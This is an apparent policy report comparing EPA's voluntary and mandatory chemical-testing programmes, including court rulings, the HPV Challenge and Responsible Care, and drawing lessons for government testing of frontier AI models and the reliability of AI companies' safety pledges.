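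This was probably too optimistic. In June 1984, while the case was pending, EPA had accepted a voluntary programme for four fluoroalkenes, a group of industrial gases, and Duffy added that programme to those that had to become rules. EPA issued a test rule, which manufacturers challenged in *Ausimont* until they lost in 1988. The rule may have demanded more than the agreement had, but the case suggests that companies willing to volunteer tests may still resist a legal duty to do them.

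EPA also tried to speed up its rules. It had been using a two-phase process, first deciding which effects companies had to test for and later approving their methods. Duffy allowed this, but held that EPA must finish rules within a reasonable time. In the Federal Register (1985), EPA announced that it would normally propose the effects, methods and deadlines together. EPA did finish rules, but slowly. The EHA rule, which it proposed in the same issue, took two and a half years from the committee's listing. Biphenyl, another chemical in the lawsuit, had taken longer. The committee designated it in May 1982, and EPA's *Toxic Substances; Biphenyl Test Rule* (1985) became final in September 1985, when companies still had to submit their test protocols for approval.

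### Enforceable consent agreements

EPA designed its 1986 enforceable consent agreements to keep the advantages of negotiation while meeting Duffy's objections. EPA's *Procedures Governing Testing Consent Agreements and Test Rules* claimed an "implied authority" to make such agreements if they had procedural safeguards equivalent to those of a rule.

The new procedure made it much harder for EPA and a company to make a private deal. EPA had to keep minutes of the meetings and put the proposals exchanged there in a public file. For chemicals on the testing committee's fast track, it had to end talks after ten weeks unless they were likely to produce a draft within another four weeks. If the talks failed and EPA could make the necessary findings, it would begin a rulemaking.

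Outsiders also had something close to a veto, because anyone who had asked in time to join or monitor the negotiations could object to the draft in writing. EPA could reject an objection only if it was late, unexplained, made in bad faith, or irrelevant to whether the agreement would achieve TSCA's purposes. A manufacturer's refusal to sign did not block an agreement if the others could do the testing.

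According to EPA's *Contents of consent agreements*, each agreement had to include test standards, reasonable deadlines, a requirement to follow good laboratory practice, and a statement that the results would be announced to the public. Bergeson and colleagues add that consent agreements, like test rules, carried penalties for noncompliance and required notice of exports. These terms fixed several of the defects Duffy listed.

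Another defect was that an agreement bound only its signatories, so it placed no duties on a small producer that stayed out. It was also unclear whether citizens could sue to enforce an agreement. TSCA, as in force in 2006, allowed people to sue companies that violated the Act or a test rule, but it did not mention consent agreements under section 4. A group that wanted to enforce an agreement would have had to argue that breaking it violated the Act itself.

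Companies that signed also gave up their chance to challenge the testing requirements in court. This seems fair, since they had agreed to the requirements and, in return, could influence the design of the tests early. But unlike companies that tested under a rule, they had no right to reimbursement from competitors that benefited from the data.

EPA treated a signed consent agreement as a reason for not starting a test rule. Duffy had rejected a similar argument, that a negotiated programme makes a rule unnecessary. But a company could drop out of the old programmes, whereas EPA could penalise it for breaking a consent agreement. EPA still had to infer its authority to use these agreements from the Act, which explains the doubts in its own legal memorandum. Congress removed much of that uncertainty in 2016 by naming consent agreements in section 4 as a way to require testing.

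Binding agreements could be slow because they needed consensus. EPA proposed testing 1,2-ethylene dichloride in 1996, as part of a rule on 21 air pollutants. EPA's *1,2-Ethylene Dichloride; Final Enforceable Consent Agreement and Testing Consent Order* (2003) announced a consent agreement with eight companies seven years later. Talks about PFOA, a persistent industrial chemical, began in April 2003. EPA said then that it could often conclude such agreements in less than a year, but Bergeson and colleagues reported in 2005 that the meetings were continuing. EPA's *Amendments to Enforceable Consent Agreement Procedural Rules* (2010) set a firm deadline for ending negotiations.

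### When a court will infer a finding

Two later decisions show that Duffy's ruling is much narrower than a general bar on voluntary programmes run by agencies with the power to require tests.

In 1998 the government announced the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge, in which companies volunteered safety data on chemicals made or imported at more than a million pounds a year, of which there were about 2,800. A coalition that included the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued EPA in 2002 to stop the programme and make EPA write a test rule, arguing that EPA had already made de facto findings.

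EPA conceded that companies produced all these chemicals in substantial quantities. It also conceded that, where it had reviewed a company's summary of the data and not objected to the proposed tests, it had in effect found that data were lacking and testing was necessary. In 1984, by contrast, Duffy had needed to infer a finding of necessity. The only question left was whether EPA had also found that the chemicals reached people or the environment in substantial amounts.

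Swain (2004), in *Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine v. Leavitt*, held that EPA had not made the findings that would oblige it to require testing. The plaintiffs relied on EPA's public statements about the 2,800 chemicals at issue, for example that they were widespread and present in household products. But some of the chemicals stay inside closed industrial systems, so the statements could not be true of all of them. Only EPA's Administrator and one assistant administrator could make the findings, and they had not examined the question. There was also no sign that the statements were based on the kind of analysis EPA would do for a formal finding.

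The Second Circuit agreed in *Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine v. Johnson*, in an opinion by Wesley (2006). The plaintiffs had asked why EPA and the companies would spend money on tests if EPA hadn't concluded that the law required them. Wesley suggested public opinion, political pressure, a sincere wish to protect health, and fear of lawsuits as possible reasons. An agency's decision to run a voluntary programme is therefore weak evidence that it has made a finding.

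Wesley also explained why the 1984 case was different. The testing committee had to consider factors such as production, release and health risks before it recommended a chemical, so its recommendation could stand in for the missing findings about risk or exposure. EPA also had a legal deadline for accepting or rejecting the recommendation, and did neither. No law required EPA to make such a decision about the HPV chemicals.

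The two courts also refused to stop the voluntary programme. The plaintiffs had sued under a provision that let a court order EPA to perform a duty. Swain noted that this provision would not have allowed her to end the programme even if EPA had been required to issue a rule.

These limits are sensible, because an agency should be able to express concern about a group of products without having to regulate every one. But they also give an agency that wants to avoid a duty a reason not to study the question too closely, because a court will probably conclude that there was no de facto finding if the agency never completes its analysis. The plaintiffs could still have argued under general administrative law that EPA *should* have made the findings, but that is a different case and often a harder one to win.

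### Applying the ruling to AI: analysis, not settled law

These cases apply to AI only by analogy. A district judge's reading of a chemicals law would not bind a court in a dispute about AI, although the Second Circuit later approved that reading, which makes it more persuasive.

In *NRDC v. EPA*, Duffy could rule against EPA because Congress had ordered the agency to start a rule or explain why not. No federal statute places a similar duty on any agency for AI models, or requires testing of them. CAISI therefore isn't evading a testing duty when it relies on agreements, and neither is the NSA when it reviews models under the June 2026 order. Even if someone thinks the tests are inadequate, there is no testing duty for a court to enforce, and *NRDC v. EPA* gives no ground for calling these arrangements unlawful.

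The issue could arise sooner under state law, because Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If a developer skipped its audit and the state accepted a CAISI evaluation instead, a critic could argue, as NRDC did, that officials had replaced what the legislature required with something they found more convenient. State courts might not let the critic sue, and officials usually have wide discretion over which violations to pursue. Still, a CAISI test of a model's cyber capabilities would be a poor replacement for an audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework.

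#### Is designation a de facto finding?

The NSA director's decision to designate a covered frontier model looks much more like a finding than EPA's statements about HPV chemicals did. The director has authority to make the decision, and it concerns one model rather than thousands of products. If the threshold had legal consequences, a court would have little need to infer a finding, because the designation would itself be a formal decision.

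But a designation is narrower than a finding under section 4 of TSCA, because it concerns cyber capability, not the overall risk of harm. Since a designation follows testing, it could more naturally serve to require further tests or added safeguards than to require a first round of tests.

A designation also creates no legal duty, so calling it a de facto finding would change nothing today. The label could matter if Congress copied the original section 4 and ordered the Commerce Department to require tests whenever the department found that a model may present an unreasonable risk. If the NSA then designated a model and Commerce accepted the developer's voluntary tests instead of requiring any, critics would say that the government had already found a risk. Commerce could reply that the NSA is a different agency applying a different standard, and that Commerce's own officials have made no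 finding. Commerce would have a decent chance of winning under the reasoning in the HPV cases.

Critics would have a better case if Congress required Commerce to respond to each designation by a deadline, as EPA had to respond to the testing committee. Even then, they would need to know about the designation, and reviews under the June framework can stay secret, unlike the committee's recommendations, which were public.

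CAISI's testing agreements would be weaker evidence than a designation. They show that officials think testing is useful, but officials may want to learn about a new technology, help developers or improve their methods without having concluded that a particular model is dangerous.

#### What a testing law should say about voluntary substitutes

A future testing law should say directly whether voluntary tests can replace required ones. Otherwise officials and courts may end up arguing about it, as they did over the word "necessary" in TSCA. It would be reasonable to allow substitutes for AI, since a developer may already have run a better test than the agency would have ordered. The experience with chemicals suggests several conditions:

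- **A deadline and public reasons.** The agency should have to require a test, accept a substitute or explain why it wants neither. Twelve months would be far too long for AI models, so Congress would need to set the limit in weeks.
- **A distinction between results and promises.** The agency could accept completed tests if they meet its standards. A promise of future tests should count only if the developer signs a binding agreement with penalties for breaking it.
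- **Duties for developers that don't sign.** An agreement with five leading developers would not cover a sixth. The agency should keep the power to require tests from the others without first proving that their models are dangerous.
- **Public notice.** The agency should publish the fact that it accepted a substitute, which risks the tests covered and a summary of the results, while keeping dangerous details secret.
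- **Someone who can challenge the decision.** Otherwise an agency and a developer could agree on a weak test, and nobody else would have standing to object.

EPA's consent procedure would need changes to meet the last of these conditions. Its negotiations were open to the public, which would be unsuitable for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. Its consensus rule could also let a rival developer delay an agreement by raising plausible objections. Congress could instead reserve the right to object for independent experts who have security clearances, and set a short deadline for their objections.

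In Vinyl Institute v. EPA (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that the non-public part of EPA's record did not count when the court reviewed an order to test a chemical. If Congress adopted the same standard of review for AI, an agency might be unable to defend a testing order that relied on classified cyber benchmarks. It might then accept voluntary tests instead, even if its classified evidence was strong. Congress could avoid this by letting judges examine classified evidence privately, or by choosing a trigger for required testing that doesn't depend on such evidence.

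The law should also specify whether federal testing overrides state requirements. Under TSCA, a federal test rule could override state and local programmes, but a voluntary agreement could not. Congress should be careful about changing this for AI. If a voluntary federal test exempted a developer from California's or Illinois's law, the developer could avoid an enforceable state duty by making an unenforceable promise.

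## Do companies join voluntary programmes and complete the tests?

Even where a regulator can lawfully accept voluntary tests, companies may not complete them. In EPA's largest voluntary programme for chemicals, companies signed up for nearly nine in ten of the eligible chemicals, but two and a half years after the deadline they had delivered final data for only about half of those. A participation rate alone would not show this shortfall, so it helps to ask separately whether companies join, whether they finish what they promised, and whether outsiders can read the results.

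### The High Production Volume Challenge

EPA began the HPV Challenge in October 1998, in response to its survey of missing safety data on high-volume chemicals. A full set of basic data covered six subjects: acute toxicity, toxicity from repeated doses, effects on reproduction and development, genetic mutations, harm to wildlife, and what happens to the chemical in the environment. The chemical manufacturers' trade association did its own study that year, which supported EPA's results. The association, the American Petroleum Institute and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) all joined the launch.

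A company that took part agreed to "sponsor" a chemical, alone or with other manufacturers. The process had five steps:

1. The sponsor writes to EPA, naming the chemical and the year in which it will submit its plan.
2. It summarises the existing studies in enough detail for a scientist to judge them without the full reports. It also submits a test plan showing how it will fill any gaps.
3. EPA posts both documents online, and anyone can comment for 120 days.
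4. The sponsor considers the comments, does any tests that are still needed and submits its final data by the end of 2004.
5. EPA makes all the data public by the end of 2005.

Companies could instead work through a parallel international programme, which didn't require a test plan or allow public comment. Both programmes produced only screening data, which could help EPA decide which chemicals to examine further but weren't enough to fully assess a chemical's risks.

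Companies signed up quickly. Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* quotes one of the group's lawyers, who said the first round of commitments equalled nearly 20 years of progress at the earlier pace. By July 2004, 401 companies and 103 consortia were sponsoring 1,371 chemicals directly, and companies had sponsored another 851 through the international programme. EPA wrote in its progress report that year, *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, that participation had "exceeded all expectations".

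EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks* still puts the number of sponsored chemicals at more than 2,200. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, used a stricter count. From the 2,782 chemicals on EPA's original list, he subtracted 193 that governments were already sponsoring and 425 that EPA had exempted or removed, mostly because companies no longer made them in such large amounts. Companies had sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88 per cent. EPA's total is higher because it includes chemicals that were never on the original list.

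Denison then checked how much of the promised work EPA or the international programme had received by July 2007:

| | Sponsored directly | Sponsored through the international programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals sponsored | 1,165 | 734 | 1,899 |
| First submission received | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) | 1,515 (80%) |
| Final data submitted | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) | 959 (51%) |

Companies had finished about 44 per cent of all 2,164 eligible chemicals. This figure may be too high, because Denison generally counted data sent directly to EPA as final if the sponsor said they were. When EPA drafted its first five hazard assessments from final submissions, it found gaps in at least two.

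Companies weren't responsible for all of the delay. In the international programme, a government had to review each company's draft before other countries saw it, so companies had less control over the timing. EPA asked sponsors not to start testing until the comment period had closed, but by July 2007 it hadn't commented on any of the 31 most recent submissions whose comment periods were over.

Some companies had little excuse, though. In April 2004 EPA wrote to sponsors whose test plans were late, but 24 sponsors still owed plans for 47 chemicals that July. EPA expected to have them by the end of the year. Three years later, sponsors had still submitted nothing for 31 of the chemicals they had taken on directly. EPA had publicly praised these companies for volunteering, and it had no way to penalise them.

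### The chemicals nobody sponsored

EPA had said it would require tests on "orphans", the chemicals that nobody sponsored. There were 330 orphans in 2004 and 265 in 2007, and by 2007 EPA had required tests for only 16, or about 6 per cent. GAO told a Senate committee in 2006 that the Challenge was "laudable" but that companies had still not agreed to provide data on more than 200 chemicals.

According to EPA's *Basic Information*, the agency used rules to collect data on the orphans, including rules that made companies hand over unpublished studies. More than 13 years after the Challenge began, EPA still had only a proposal for the last 45 orphans, and it would require tests for only 23 of them (Denison and Tracy, 2012).

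The companies that refused therefore avoided testing for years, while their competitors paid for tests. This is one of the more serious weaknesses of the Challenge, because a company that refuses may have more to hide than one that volunteers. But nobody has shown that the orphans were more dangerous than the other chemicals, and some of their makers may simply have been small or about to stop production.

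### Old data and new tests

The Challenge made public a lot of information that companies already had. By 2004 they had submitted summaries of about 11,600 existing studies, and EPA found that 59 per cent of these had not been public when the programme began. EPA might have needed decades to get those 6,800 studies by writing rules.

Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the data points they were supposed to provide. For another 30 to 40 per cent, they proposed estimates from computer models or from test results on similar chemicals, and existing studies covered the rest. They grouped about 80 per cent of the chemicals so that they could use results for one chemical where another in its group had none.

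EPA allowed companies to submit estimates instead of new test results. Estimates cost less and spare laboratory animals, but a company can also save money by wrongly claiming that two chemicals are similar. For 83 per cent of the submissions that EPA or Environmental Defense reviewed, at least one of them said that more testing was or might be needed, sometimes only because the company had left out information. They also disputed the grouping in nearly half of the proposals that grouped chemicals.

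The quality of first submissions fell over time, according to one campaign group, Environmental Defense. Its average grade for the plans it reviewed dropped from 3.4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. The companies with the best data may have submitted first, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies became more careless. Sponsors revised many plans after receiving comments, but nobody could require them to.

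### What the public could see

Anyone could read and comment on the plans that companies sent to EPA, but few people did. By 2004 Environmental Defense had commented on 89 per cent of them. Two animal welfare groups had commented on 62 per cent, mainly to say whether they accepted the proposed use of animals. Everyone else together had commented on fewer than 3 per cent. Public review of the plans depended heavily on one organisation having the staff and money to do it.

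Progress was also hard to follow. The chemical industry had promised an online system for tracking commitments but abandoned it, so Environmental Defense built its own. EPA opened a searchable database only in April 2006, and a year later it covered 873 chemicals. Companies had reported results for the same kind of test in different units, which made the chemicals hard to compare.

This left room for exaggeration. Denison wrote that the trade association repeatedly claimed the Challenge was finished and had provided complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals, roughly the number companies had *promised* to cover. Outsiders could show that the claim was wrong because EPA had published a list of eligible chemicals and the deadlines for the work at the start.

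### Was the Challenge a success?

Denison gave the chemical industry a D overall, with a B+ for sponsorship and an F for final submissions, and gave EPA a C−. But three years earlier, Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004) quoted him calling the programme as a whole "incredibly successful". The final deadline had not yet passed, and sign-up was most of what anyone could measure.

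An F is fair by the standard of what companies promised, but it looks harsh next to what EPA had achieved with its legal powers. EPA had required tests on about 200 chemicals in 30 years. The Challenge produced data that sponsors called final, or that the international programme had approved, for 959 chemicals in less than nine years. The numbers aren't quite comparable, since a test rule could demand more thorough tests and the Challenge mostly collected old results. But Denison himself wrote that the Challenge was making basic data public on more chemicals, and much faster, than any earlier effort.

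The Challenge therefore suggests that voluntary programmes can get companies to share what they already know, but it is much weaker evidence that companies will volunteer for new and expensive tests.

EPA had hoped that companies would keep testing chemicals as production grew, but the programme didn't make testing routine either. By 2007, annual production of another 574 eligible chemicals had passed a million pounds each. Companies had sponsored 231 of these (40 per cent) in an industry-run extension of the programme, but no submissions under it were public yet. This matters for AI because its products change far faster than chemical products, and each new model needs new tests.

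### The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program

The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program had an almost identical sign-up rate but a much worse result. In December 2000 EPA asked manufacturers to help assess the risks to children from 23 chemicals that scientists had found in human tissue, food, water or air. By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 consortia had volunteered to sponsor 20 of them, or 87 per cent.

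The programme had three tiers, each with more detailed data than the last. In the first, a sponsor summarised what it knew about a chemical's toxicity and children's exposure to it, described the risk, and said what further data it needed. A panel of outside experts reviewed the submission, and EPA decided whether to ask for second-tier data. The sponsor then chose whether to continue, and had the same choice before the third tier.

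EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children’s Health Protection Goals* (2011) gives several reasons for the failure:

- EPA chose the chemicals badly. It didn't consider how children behave, for example by putting things in their mouths, or which chemicals are common in children's products.
- Some companies chose not to collect and submit the information.
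- EPA decided not to use its legal powers to make them do so.
- EPA worked slowly, and companies and EPA completed only a fraction of the assessments.
- EPA had no good way to explain the results to the public.

EPA asked for comments on the programme in 2006 and revised the process, but no chemical ever went through the revised version. By 2011 the programme had stopped operating, and EPA had no plans to revive it, replace it or formally end it.

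The tiers let companies leave the programme just when more data were needed. EPA would ask for more only when the first tier had left a question about the risk to children. The next tests would cost more and might produce unfavourable results, so a company that was willing to summarise old studies could reasonably decide to stop there. The same problem could arise in AI testing if a developer agrees to a quick first evaluation but can refuse the longer one needed to follow up a worrying result.

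According to Bergeson and colleagues, EPA had made clear that it would write a test rule for any chemical that had no volunteers. The Inspector General recommended that EPA use its legal powers where appropriate in a new programme. EPA accepted the findings in general but didn't explicitly agree to develop a workable plan for doing so.

### The nanomaterials programme

EPA had less success with its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which began in January 2008. EPA asked companies to report what they knew about materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre and, in a separate part of the programme, to help develop new data. By the time of EPA's interim report a year later, 29 companies and associations had submitted information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to help develop new data. EPA estimated that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials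 likely to be on the market, and concluded that most companies were not inclined to test voluntarily. In 2017 it issued a rule requiring manufacturers to report existing information, but not to do new tests.

### Two contrasts from food

Participation can be very high in a voluntary programme. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has invited developers of genetically engineered crops to consult it before they sell food made from those crops. The developer submits a summary of its safety and nutrition data, FDA scientists ask questions, and the agency writes to the developer when it has no more. The FDA does no tests of its own. In 2001, when it proposed making advance notice mandatory, it said it believed that developers had consulted it about every such crop on the market. It never finished the rule. There are few developers, and grain buyers and foreign regulators also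 want evidence of safety, so a developer would gain little by skipping the consultation. AI also has few leading developers, but their customers are generally still willing to buy a model that the government hasn't tested.

The FDA's system for other food ingredients gives the opposite result. A company can decide that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without telling the agency. Many companies voluntarily send the FDA a notice, but the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2013 that companies had made about 1,000 of these decisions without doing so. GAO recommended in 2010 that the FDA require companies to report basic information about these decisions, but the agency kept notices voluntary when it finished its rule in 2016. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to make these decisions without notice,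 and later that year the government put a proposal for mandatory notices on its regulatory agenda. The missing notices don't show that the ingredients are harmful, but without them the FDA can't know how many safety assessments companies have done or how good they were.

### AI companies and their pledges

For AI, researchers have mostly scored companies' promises and public statements, because they can't see the tests themselves.

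*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledges. It used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments and gave companies credit for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

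A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised work. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies publish than of what they complete. Still, the companies made these promises to the public, which can't rely on promises it can't check.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed a later set of promises, the safety frameworks that twelve companies published following the Seoul summit of 2024. These frameworks describe how the companies would identify and control severe risks. The researchers, who work or have worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored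 highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

These scores measure how much a company has promised in writing, not whether it does it. A company that scores 10 per cent could still do everything in its framework, or test much more thoroughly than its framework requires. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the scoring involves subjective judgment.

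A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices would score 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

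The wording of the frameworks also makes it hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. If a company says only that it may consider a pause, nobody can show that it broke its word by carrying on. The HPV Challenge at least had a fixed list of data and a due date. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

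### Late and missing reports

Some AI companies have released models before publishing the safety reports that normally go with them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool that February and published its report after a similar gap. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it in August.

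Google and OpenAI could have finished their tests before release and taken longer to write them up, so their late reports don't prove that they tested late. But outsiders couldn't check this at the time, and people were already using the models. Since then, SB 53's reporting deadline has made such delays riskier for large developers in California.

Government testers have also had trouble getting early access. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let UK AISI test their models before release, although they had backed such testing at a summit in Britain the previous November. Access improved later that year, when British and American testers jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The delay suggests that a general promise of access may not lead to much testing until the two sides agree on the details.

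### The programmes compared

The three measures often give different impressions of the same programme:

| Programme | Joining | Finishing | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV Challenge | Sponsors for 88% of eligible chemicals | Final data for 51% of sponsored chemicals, two and a half years after the deadline | Plans and data public, but hard to search and compare |
| Children's chemical programme | Sponsors for 20 of 23 chemicals | A fraction of the assessments | Little that parents could easily use |
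| Nanomaterials programme | About 90% of materials unreported after a year | Four companies agreed to help develop new data | Totals in EPA's interim report |
| Consultation on engineered crops | Every developer, as far as the FDA knew in 2001 | Ends when the FDA has no more questions | FDA letters and summaries |
| Food ingredients that companies declare safe | Unknown, because notice is voluntary | Unknown | Only when a company sends a notice |
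| White House AI pledges of 2023 | 16 companies | Not directly measurable from public evidence | Average score a little over half |
| AI safety frameworks | 12 companies by December 2025 | Not measured; median score of 18% for what they promise | Frameworks public, but some model reports late or missing |

A high sign-up rate is a poor predictor of whether companies complete the tests. The HPV Challenge and the children's programme had nearly the same rate, but only one of them produced much data. A low rate is more informative, because companies that don't join won't complete any tests under the programme.

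Outsiders can't calculate a completion rate for AI testing like the one for the HPV Challenge. They can't tell from CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations how many models developers released without one, or how many evaluations ended before the testers had done everything they planned. EPA avoided this problem by listing the eligible chemicals before it asked for volunteers. The Joint Commitment's signatories have at least set themselves some deadlines, starting at the end of December 2026.

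## How the prospect of regulation changes what companies volunteer

Companies sometimes volunteer for tests because they hope to avoid a law. A company that expects a regulator to impose expensive rules may offer a cheaper programme of its own, but it has less reason to offer anything if it thinks regulation is unlikely. Requiring regulators to find a risk before they act makes regulation less likely, so it may also reduce what companies volunteer.

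### The most a company will offer

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this kind of bargain for pollution in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Applied to testing, a simplified version goes like this:

1. A regulator asks a company to run some tests voluntarily.
2. If the company refuses, there is a probability p that the government will impose a mandate costing the company C.
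3. On average, refusing therefore costs the company p × C.
4. The company agrees only if the voluntary tests cost no more than that.

This gives the most a company will volunteer, and it may bargain for less. The regulator also has reasons to settle, since it could get nothing if it fails to secure a mandate. In a related working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli show that with only one company, some agreement always benefits both sides. But the agreement may be very modest, because the amount of pollution the company cuts depends on how likely legislation is. If legislation is likely enough, the company may cut as much as would be best for society.

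Suppose that a testing mandate would cost a company $10 million. Before the mandate can take effect, the regulator must make a finding of risk (a 40 per cent chance), decide to act on it (50 per cent) and win in court (60 per cent). The mandate then has a 12 per cent chance of taking effect, so the company would volunteer at most $1.2 million of testing. If the law required no finding, the chance would be 30 per cent and the limit would be $3 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much one extra legal step can lower the amount a company would volunteer.

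| | Finding made | Agency acts | Rule survives in court | p | Most the company volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | $1.2 million |
| No finding required | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | $3 million |
| No finding required, and the rule is easier to defend | – | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | $4 million |

 The chance of surviving in court is higher in the last row because companies would have less to attack without a finding.

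Delay, a familiar problem with EPA's test rules, lowers the limit further. A company that discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year would count a $10 million bill due in five years as about $6.2 million today. If the regulator had to make a finding of risk first, the company would then volunteer only about $750,000.

Voluntary tests can also be cheaper than required ones, because the company has more choice about how to do them. If it could do the same work for $6 million, it would volunteer all of it at a p of 0.6, and the regulator would never have to use its power. At a p of 0.12, it would pay for only a fifth of the work.

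### What the calculation leaves out

Companies can change p by lobbying. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the chance of legislation as the outcome of a lobbying contest. If the company in the example could cut p from 0.12 to 0.05 by spending $500,000 on lobbying, its expected cost from a mandate would fall by $700,000, for a net saving of $200,000. The regulator could then get less testing from the company.

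A threat aimed at a whole industry also lets some companies benefit from tests that others pay for. Segerson and Miceli found that this free riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000), found that some companies still have a reason to join, though the result is inefficient for society. Suppose Congress would drop a testing bill if four of the five leading AI developers tested voluntarily. Each of the four would keep testing if it thought stopping would revive the bill. The fifth would pay nothing, much like the makers of the chemicals that nobody sponsored in EPA's HPV Challenge.

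Some companies would test even if p were zero. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist that improves its products' environmental quality to build a reputation with consumers. An AI developer might test because its customers want reliable models, or because good records would help it defend against a negligence suit. If those benefits were worth $2 million to the company in the example, it would volunteer up to $3.2 million. So a large voluntary programme doesn't show that a company fears regulation.

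The calculation also assumes that a mandate would hurt the company. A leading developer might gain from a mandate that hurt its smaller rivals more, so the threat of one would give it no reason to volunteer. It might still run the tests to show legislators that testing is practical.

### Responsible Care

Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that many researchers think voluntary programmes need a strong threat behind them. One of the better-known studies of a programme without penalties is about Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association started in October 1989. The chemical industry had a bad reputation, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

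Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialist staff but set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies assessed their own progress and didn't need outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone for this.

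*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then tested whether members of the programme improved faster on this measure than other firms after 1990.

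Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year for firms, on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4, and 0.021 points for individual facilities. Both differences were small but statistically significant, and neither remained significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or between facilities. That method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms by 1996. The study is therefore decent evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed it.

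The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. But the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If that attention led non-members to improve faster, the programme did some good, but it would look worse in a comparison of members with non-members.

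Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were also more likely to be members. They may have joined for protection, since a company accused of negligence could cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox also mention that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more.

King and Lenox didn't measure how likely regulation was, or compare Responsible Care statistically with a programme that had penalties. They do contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that an earlier study had credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if a plant ignored the institute. The institute had twice given the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. However, the nuclear industry also had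 fewer companies and less competition, and either might explain its better record. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete hard.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a reply to the study, which said that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and that its new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checkers.

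King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law already required facilities to report their emissions. Nobody could do a similar study of AI testing with the information developers now have to publish.

### Checking and threatening

A threat may persuade a company to make a promise that it then doesn't keep. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and asked when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance.

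Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

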